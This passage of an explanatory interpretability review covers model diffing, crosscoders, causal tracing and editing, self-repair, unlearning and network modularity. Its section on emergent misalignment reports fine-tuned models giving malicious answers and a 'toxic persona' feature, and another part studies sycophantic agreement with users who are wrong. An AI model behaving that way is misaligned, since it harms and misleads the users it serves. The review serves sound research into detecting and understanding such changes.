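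To measure how useful this information was, they gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With at most five prompts to the models, the agent identified at least the general topic for 91 per cent of them. An agent without this information managed 39 per cent, even with fifty prompts. Only 30 per cent of the first agent's answers were detailed enough to earn one of the two highest grades, compared with 1 per cent of the second agent's.

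To test whether these readable traces affect the model's behaviour, the researchers replaced the component of each activation along the average difference with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary web text. In those two models, replacing other directions drawn from the model's own activity had almost no effect. The traces therefore seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always assigning somewhat higher probability to cake-related text.

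This limits how far the result applies to other kinds of training. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 on the five-point scale, though the models also tended to learn the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. A method that works well on these artificial test models may therefore find nothing in a model used in an ordinary product.

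Two studies compare the models' outputs instead. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks tokens by how much fine-tuning changed their scores as possible next words. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model reads the answers of both versions and proposes differences. This method detected that one model had learned to give harmful advice and that its answers had become much shorter. A rival method passed the answers through a separate model and compared the features that a sparse autoencoder found there. It missed the change in length. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Comparing outputs can be enough to find what changed, but it doesn't show which part of the model carries the change.

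### One dictionary for two models

Sparse autoencoders, described in the first section, offer a finer comparison than an average difference. The simplest approach is to fit one to the original model and see which of its features become more active after fine-tuning. But this autoencoder may lack features that fine-tuning created. Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to continue training the autoencoder in stages, changing the data and the model separately, so that researchers can tell whether a feature changed because of the new text or the new model.

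Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, fit a single dictionary to both models from the start. For each text, a crosscoder computes one strength *f*ⱼ for every feature *j*. It gives each feature two directions, one per model, and reconstructs both sets of activations from the same strengths:

base activation ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ × (base direction of *j*)

chat activation ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ × (chat direction of *j*)

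Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. In the original L1 version, the penalty on a feature is its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. If a feature's base direction shrinks to zero while its chat direction does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers took such features to be the concepts that chat training had introduced.

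Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the penalty can produce this appearance by itself. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 and contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation. With a penalty weight of 0.8, the cost of a direction of length *d* is

(contribution − *d*)² + 0.8*d*

The optimal length is the contribution minus 0.4, or zero if that is negative. This gives 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so a feature that the base model has at 30 per cent strength looks entirely new. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

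The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2 when they are active together at the same strength. The crosscoder can therefore represent the same concept twice, once as new in the chat model and once as exclusive to the base model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

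They proposed two corrections. Latent scaling measures what multiple of a supposedly new feature best fits each model's activations. In the example above, the ratio of the two multiples is 0.3, which shows that the base model has the feature too. The other correction is to train a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length and instead keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average number per token. Listing a concept twice then uses up two places instead of one.

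On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed it. These features responded, for example, to harmful requests, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings.

A causal test supported the correction. The researchers took the base model's activations halfway through the network, added selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 per cent of the gap, while the other half closed only 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, the supposedly more chat-specific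 half did no better than the rest.

However, over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's also worked about as well as adding the best features. The researchers also point out that a crosscoder cannot show whether a feature is new or an old one that now responds to different inputs.

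Narrow fine-tuning poses the opposite problem, because the changes are so small that a crosscoder may use all its capacity on shared features and miss them. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference itself. They tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. They counted a trial as a success if at least one of the features found had a meaning that fitted the fine-tuning and changed the model's behaviour when they steered with it. Their method succeeded on all ten models, and the best earlier crosscoder on six. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out. For the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, though, steering had weak and inconsistent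 effects unless the prompt was a question about favourite animals.

### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

The most closely studied change of recent years is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on computer code with security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. They looked for the internal change in four steps:

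1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pre-training text.
2. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.
4. They examined the texts that activated those ten.

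The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. That activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while misbehaviour appeared in the tests only when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

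No single feature accounts for the whole change. Several of the ten features related to sarcasm, and different features controlled different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for instance, led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and the fine-tuning had been short.

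Others have confined the change by making the update small. A LoRA adapter leaves the old weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In the smallest case, called rank 1, the new matrix is

*W* + *b* *a*ᵀ

According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix. For an input *x*, the adapter computes how far *x* lies along direction *a* and adds that multiple of direction *b* to the matrix's output. The location of the update is known by design, and removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

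Full fine-tuning may not change a model in the same way as training a low-rank adapter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same insecure-code data, starting weights and prompt format. Adapter training made the model broadly misaligned and moved its activations towards a misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning did not make it broadly misaligned, and moved its activations in the opposite direction. This may be an exception, since full fine-tuning has caused broad misalignment in other models and with other data. But it shows that adapter training does not always reproduce the effects of full fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models. This does not prove that the models work alike, because different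 attention heads can write to the same direction.

### New mechanisms, or old ones at a different strength?

Many of these results, including the work on entity tracking, suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why models agree with users who are wrong. It ranks the attention heads behind this tendency in Llama-3.1-8B before and after the model became a chat assistant. Seven of the ten most important early heads, and nine of the ten most important late ones, were the same in both versions. The effects of the late heads had a correlation of 0.96 between versions. The early heads became stronger, with the average effect of the top ten rising from 0.051 to 0.116. The base model had no chat format, so some of this increase may come from the format of the prompts rather than the training.

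Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned various personas in pre-training and that fine-tuning amplified the bad ones. Their results fit this explanation but are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because the autoencoder was trained on pre-training text. A feature that first appeared in fine-tuning would have had no entry of its own in the autoencoder, so the test was unlikely to find a new persona.

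Steering the original model has a similar weakness. Kassem and colleagues took a feature from a model that had learned false facts about cakes and used it to steer the original model, which then agreed that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F. Without steering, it correctly disagreed. The experiment shows that the original model's later layers respond to the added direction, but not that the model could have produced that direction itself, since the researchers supplied it.

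Stronger connections can also change which parts a researcher identifies as the mechanism. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter roughly halved the size of the smallest circuit that a standard search found for a behaviour. Fine-tuning can thus concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, so a list of the parts that mattered in the original model may not be accurate for the fine-tuned one.

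Fine-tuning most clearly adds something new when it teaches a model a fact it could not have learned earlier. Nief and colleagues used invented films and, in one set of experiments, invented actors, so fine-tuning must have stored the connections between them. Yet in some models it was enough to use the new weights while processing the first actor's name and the old weights for everything else, including producing the answer. The new information was therefore in a form that the old weights could already use.

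## Does locating a behaviour show where to change it?

Experiments since 2023 have cast doubt on two inferences about where a model's behaviour is located and where to change it. Many methods for editing models rest on the first, which is that if a model's knowledge of a fact sits mainly in one layer, that layer is the natural place to correct it. Researchers have also treated a successful edit at some location as evidence that the behaviour was located there.

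### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model should answer "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. Run it normally and save the activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run it again. The probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token, in one layer or a few neighbouring ones.

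Activations carry more information about the fact if restoring them brings back more of the lost probability. With this prompt, the noise lowered the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.5, that would recover 54 per cent of the loss.

Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in the early to middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that changes a single MLP matrix in that region. The change has rank 1, like the smallest adapters described in the previous section. For example, ROME can make a model locate a Madrid university in Sweden. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

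### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

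ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing had much more room to help, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It helped most clearly on an artificial task that closely imitated tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt.

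Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Information about a subject builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where a normal run carries the information, which may not be where an edit would best change the answer. The researchers still see some use in tracing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

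The study covered only short English prompts and two models that were already small by 2023 standards. Later work has mostly supported its caution, with some exceptions:

- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing put the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This comes from a handful of prompts, but a method for choosing one layer to edit should not be so sensitive to wording.
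- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer.
- *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) located individual neurons instead of layers. It reports more successful edits and less damage to unrelated facts than methods based on causal tracing, at some cost in fluency. Hase and colleagues had tested the choice of layer, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from finer localisation.

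The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also unreliable. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined edits that make a model more truthful, searching for the best possible intervention on each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. Five of these heads worked as well as those selected by localisation, although simple classifiers could not accurately detect truthfulness from the activity of any of the five. If about one in five random heads works this well, a successful edit at a particular head is poor evidence that truthfulness is located there.

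### Later layers can compensate

Ablation may not avoid this problem, even though it removes a part instead of adding a new effect, because the rest of the network responds to the removal. For example, if part A normally adds 3 to a model's score for "Paris", and a later part B adds 3 only when A has added nothing, then removing A leaves the score unchanged.

| Removed | A adds | B adds | Score for "Paris" |
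|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |

As with the redundant units in the first section, only removing both parts reveals that they matter. A record of activity would help by showing that A produces the answer in the intact network. But it would also suggest that B is irrelevant, and anyone who then tried to remove the answer by deleting only A would fail.

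McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a partial version of this self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured two effects of each layer on the score of the model's top-scoring answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score. The total effect is how far the score falls when one replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and runs the later layers on the result. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage should spread.

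The difference came from two responses to ablating an attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the researchers ablated a middle layer, offsetting about 70 per cent of the loss. Removing a middle layer that contributed 3 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.9.

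An earlier study of GPT-2 attributed such backup behaviour to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that still work when parts fail, but they did not test this.

Compensation also seems to build on how layers interact in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of the seven model families they examined. When they doubled what one layer had written, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of removing a layer and the next layer's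 reaction. The cancellation also means that a feature found in one layer's activations may be gone a layer later.

### Removing knowledge for good

Retraining gives a network more scope to recover. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations. They deleted the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names. In DistilBERT, the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The neurons most strongly associated with places had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Some of the neurons that took over had previously responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus"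 as well.

The experiment shows that a model can relearn the concept after the located neurons are deleted. It doesn't show that the concept survived the deletion, because the model could have learned it afresh from labelled place names in the retraining data. The control with random neurons also raises doubts about the localisation. In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons cut the score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the place-name neurons cut it only from 0.434 to 0.385. These scores cover all kinds of names, so they don't isolate the effect on place names, but the selected neurons were clearly not the most important ones for the task in this model.

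*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that, for removal to last, edits should target the MLP layers that look a fact up, not the later parts that extract it for the answer. If the fact remains in the residual stream, an attacker may find another way to extract it. Ordinary models have no independent record of where a fact is stored, so this choice of location can't be checked against one.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, created such a record by using a form of gradient routing to control where models stored the knowledge. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Documents about each group could update only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. The researchers then used current unlearning methods to remove the details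 of some groups. These methods did well judging by the models' answers, but their choice of which weights to change was highly imprecise, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient-based method given the correct weights erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

So location matters for removal, at least when training has confined the knowledge to known weights. This result is consistent with that of Hase and colleagues, who measured success by the model's output immediately after an edit. An edit can override a fact by changing one place that affects the answer, but to remove the fact it has to change every place from which the model could still recover it. In an ordinary model, these places may be too widespread for any small edit to reach.

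### Interventions that open a new route

Many researchers try to trace a behaviour to a direction in activation space instead of a whole layer. To test a direction, they copy the activity along it from one input to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the behaviour as intended by activating a pathway the network does not normally use.

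Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have activities (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero. The third unit carries the signal, so the output equals the input.

Running the network on 1 gives activities (1, 0, 1), and running it on 3 gives (3, 0, 3). We then copy activity from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the diagonal between the first two units. The first unit differs by 2 between the runs, and projecting this difference onto the diagonal adds 1 to each of the two units. The activities become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3, although the unit that carries the signal has not changed.

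Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that, according to earlier research, contributed little to the task. Copying activity along this direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but copying the layer's entire activity slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

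Copying activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit of the weights. The editing method ROME could therefore install a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored it, which would explain why its edits work in almost any layer.

Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. What counts as dormant can depend on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their three-unit example, rotating the axes makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They consider the distinction more meaningful in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix the activities of different components.

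Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of the part with the effect of the whole, which avoids the question of what is dormant. In the example, copying the first two units gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Copying along the diagonal alone raises the output by 2, and copying along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0), lowers it by 2. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must be moving the output in the opposite direction.

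Such excesses are common. On one benchmark, a popular method for training directions typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the directions to match the effect the network itself produces, instead of rewarding ever larger effects. By this standard, even the score for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, since copying the whole stream scored 123.6 per cent.

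### Several locations can fit equally well

Even a carefully tested location for a behaviour may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In that case, the list of components is partly arbitrary, but the account of what they compute may still be right. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable, so the choice of method affected the explanation itself.

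One way to deal with redundancy is to ablate parts together. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. He used three small models and two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question he selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the final one. Groups of 12 random neurons never had this effect. But the whole group was seldom necessary, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Testing every subset is hard to extend to larger groups, because 24 neurons have almost 17 million subsets.

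Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass several standard tests without holding the information it seems to hold. In a model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities, he found 12 neurons whose removal lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, and removing the same 12 had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions made no difference. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so they carried no detectable information about any particular capital. Like the unit in the first section whose output always stays close to 5, they supplied a constant that later layers relied on.

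### What a localisation claim needs

Someone who claims that a behaviour depends mainly on one part of a network should be able to show:

- **Necessity:** removing the part mainly damages that behaviour. Researchers should also remove likely backups together with it and check how later layers respond.
- **Sufficiency:** the part can reproduce the behaviour by itself. A learned direction should not have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it.
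- **Controls:** random parts of the same size and in the same layers have little effect. Replacing the part's activity with values from comparable inputs matters too, not only setting it to zero.
- **Prediction:** the part, fixed in advance, has the expected effect on new examples and new wordings.
- **Alternatives:** a search for other parts that pass the same tests, with a report of any it finds.
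- **Durability**, if the aim is removal: the behaviour does not return quickly under attack or retraining, compared with a model that never learned it.

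## Do ordinary networks develop separable modules on their own?

The tests in the previous section all started with a behaviour and searched for the part responsible for it. If trained networks consisted of modules, researchers could find the modules first and then work out what each one does. They have looked for modules in the connections between neurons, in the weights that a subtask needs, and in the activity of units. Ordinary networks are more modular than chance would predict, but their groups of neurons remain heavily connected to one another, and groups that look separate by one measure often don't by another. Special training can separate the groups much more cleanly, but so far it has done little to give them distinct jobs.

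### Clusters in the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and two neurons in neighbouring layers have a connection whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Clusterability is how modular a network is in structure, in the sense defined in the first section. To score a division of the neurons into groups, they use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

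n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of connections leaving the group) ÷ (total strength of connections at the group's neurons)

In the denominator, a connection between two neurons of the same group counts twice, once at each end.

Suppose neurons A and B in one layer feed neurons C and D in the next. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 4, and A–D and B–C have strength 1. If we group A with C and B with D, the connections between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each neuron's connections have a total strength of 5, so each group's total is 10, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6, which is much worse. Dividing by each group's total keeps the n-cut from favoring splits that isolate a single neuron. If A is alone in its group, all of its connections leave the group, and the n-cut is 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33.

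Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that leaves a typical group. For the best division here, that share is 20 per cent. Finding the best division of a large network would take too much computation, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method, spectral clustering, to divide each network into 12 groups. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. They also pruned the networks, setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero during further training. The last column of the table is the n-cut divided by 12.

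| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Share leaving a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2–10.4 | – | 85–87% |
| Trained | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Trained and pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| Trained with dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |

A few very strong weights can make any network look clustered. As the main control, the researchers made 50 copies of each network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer, then clustered the copies. Every trained network in the table was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The pruned networks were also more clusterable than copies in which only the weights left after pruning were shuffled among themselves, so the pattern of surviving connections doesn't fully explain the result.

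Another control tested whether training produces clusters regardless of what the network learns. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels could not memorise them, and were no more clusterable than untrained networks. With only 3,000 such images, the networks trained without dropout memorised them all, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning something, even if only arbitrary labels.

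These findings are statistically solid, but the groups are far from separate. Even in the most clusterable network in the table, about 70 per cent of a typical group's connection strength goes to other groups. When Filan and colleagues divided 40 pruned networks into two groups instead of 12, none was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies, so there was no sign that any network splits in two.

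The result also depended on the architecture and the training method. Penalizing large weights had inconsistent effects, and with one penalty the shuffled networks were far more clusterable than the trained ones. Small convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same filters at every position, were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and none were after pruning. Six larger image classifiers trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. For example, ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185.

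The researchers tested whether clusters form when a task has separate parts by placing two digits side by side in one image. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. Networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. If different regions had specialised in different kinds of input, networks trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines should also have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone, but they were not.

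### The weights that a subtask needs

A cluster of connections does not show what the neurons in it do. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) start from a function and search for the weights that perform it. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps each weight or sets it to zero. They train the mask on one subtask and penalize it for keeping weights, so that it drops those the subtask does not need. The method resembles the grafts described earlier, except that it sets the other weights to zero, while grafting returns them to their values before fine-tuning.

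They looked at whether a network uses different weights for different functions and reuses the same weights when it performs one function in several places, as a modular network should.

To test the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the networks partly separated the operations. With only the addition weights kept, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, the operations were less separate, and the wrong mask tended to produce invalid answers.

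To test the second property, the researchers gave networks four numbers and asked for two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both. The table shows accuracy when the researchers kept or removed the weights selected by the mask for *a* + *b*.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
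|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | All | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Only those selected for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All except those selected for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Only those selected for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All except those selected for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that sending both pairs of numbers to one adder is hard to learn because the same weights would have to route the data as well as transform it.

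The rows with weights removed are the more convincing evidence. The search for a mask might have found a new solution, as with grafting, but this would not explain why removing the selected weights ruins one sum but not the other. For tracing, the result is mixed. Each sum depends mainly on its own identifiable weights, but this means the network has two sets of weights for addition, and someone who found one could mistake it for the network's only addition module. In image classifiers, the masks also identified weights whose removal mainly damaged recognition of a single class.

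### Grouping units by their causes or their effects

We can also group units by their activity, but we first have to decide what makes two units alike. Suppose the refund network from the first section had three more units. P and Q both become active when a customer reports a broken product, but P raises the refund score and Q adds an apology to the reply. R becomes active for long-standing customers and also raises the refund score. P belongs with Q if we group units by what activates them, but with R if we group them by what they affect.

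Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether grouping units by upstream similarity (what drives them) and by downstream similarity (what they affect) gives the same groups. They trained 249 usable networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and compared every pair of units within a layer. The upstream measures were based on whether two units varied together across images, or were sensitive to the same changes in the pixels. The downstream measures were based on whether two units had similar effects on the outputs, or whether the effect of one on the loss depended on the activity of the other. They used each of these four measures with and without rescaling, for eight in total.

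For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, *Q*:

*Q* = (share of total similarity inside groups) − (share expected by chance)

The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two groups. Untrained networks already showed this mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly. MNIST may be too easy a task to require modules, but the result shows that what units respond to can be a poor guide to how they affect the output.

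The study also makes a high score harder to interpret. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would make networks less modular by spreading functions over many units. Instead it raised *Q* more than any other setting they tried, while the number of groups hardly changed. They attribute this to redundancy. When training randomly switches off units, it helps to have near copies, which form tight groups. This may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Such groups are real, but the units in them have largely the same function, so ablating a single unit is less informative.

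### When separate structure does not give separate function

These studies all looked for modules in networks that were free to form any groups. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) instead built the modules in and measured whether they specialised. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons each. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its module, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between modules existed. Each module received an image of a different digit. The network had to report one of the two digits if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore identify its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was even or odd.

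The same score *Q*, applied here to connections instead of similarities, measures how separate the modules are:

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

*Q* is 0 when all possible connections exist and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as their number falls to zero. When one in ten is present, *Q* is 0.41, which is very modular by the usual standard.

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** after training, they froze the modules and trained a separate small network to read each digit from one module's activity.
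- **Ablation:** they trained a readout on both modules, silenced one of them, and measured how much worse the readout became at each digit.
- **Correlation:** they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

Each method gives every module a score from 0 to 1 for each of the two digits. Specialisation is the difference between a module's two scores, averaged over the modules. Two modules can each score a perfect 1 for their own digit and still have a specialisation of only 0.2, if each also scores 0.8 for the other digit.

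On all three measures, specialisation was weak even at *Q* above 0.4 and rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. About 62 of these remain at *p* = 0.1, although the task requires sending only one bit. The modules apparently used the spare capacity to share much more. In the networks of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, the two sums stayed separate even though nothing limited the connections in the middle layers. This is probably because neither sum depended on the other, whereas here each module needed some information about its partner's digit.

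Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions:

- **The data:** when the two digits were often the same, knowing one helped to identify the other, and the modules specialised less. Using letters from two different sets increased specialisation.
- **Resources:** fewer neurons and fewer connections between modules both increased it.
- **Inputs:** separate inputs favoured it. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when a module was too small to recognise two digits by itself.
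- **Outputs:** a shared output layer produced more specialisation than separate outputs that competed to give the answer. With competing outputs, one module often took over all the decisions and had to know both digits. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also helped.

Specialisation changed even while the network processed a single pair of images. When the modules had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It kept falling when the images were noisy, which gave the modules new information to exchange at each step. An ablation at an early step could therefore suggest a division of labour that has disappeared a few steps later.

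These experiments show that one cannot infer what a module does from its boundaries, even when a designer chose those boundaries. The networks are tiny, so the results do not establish how much separation a large model would need.

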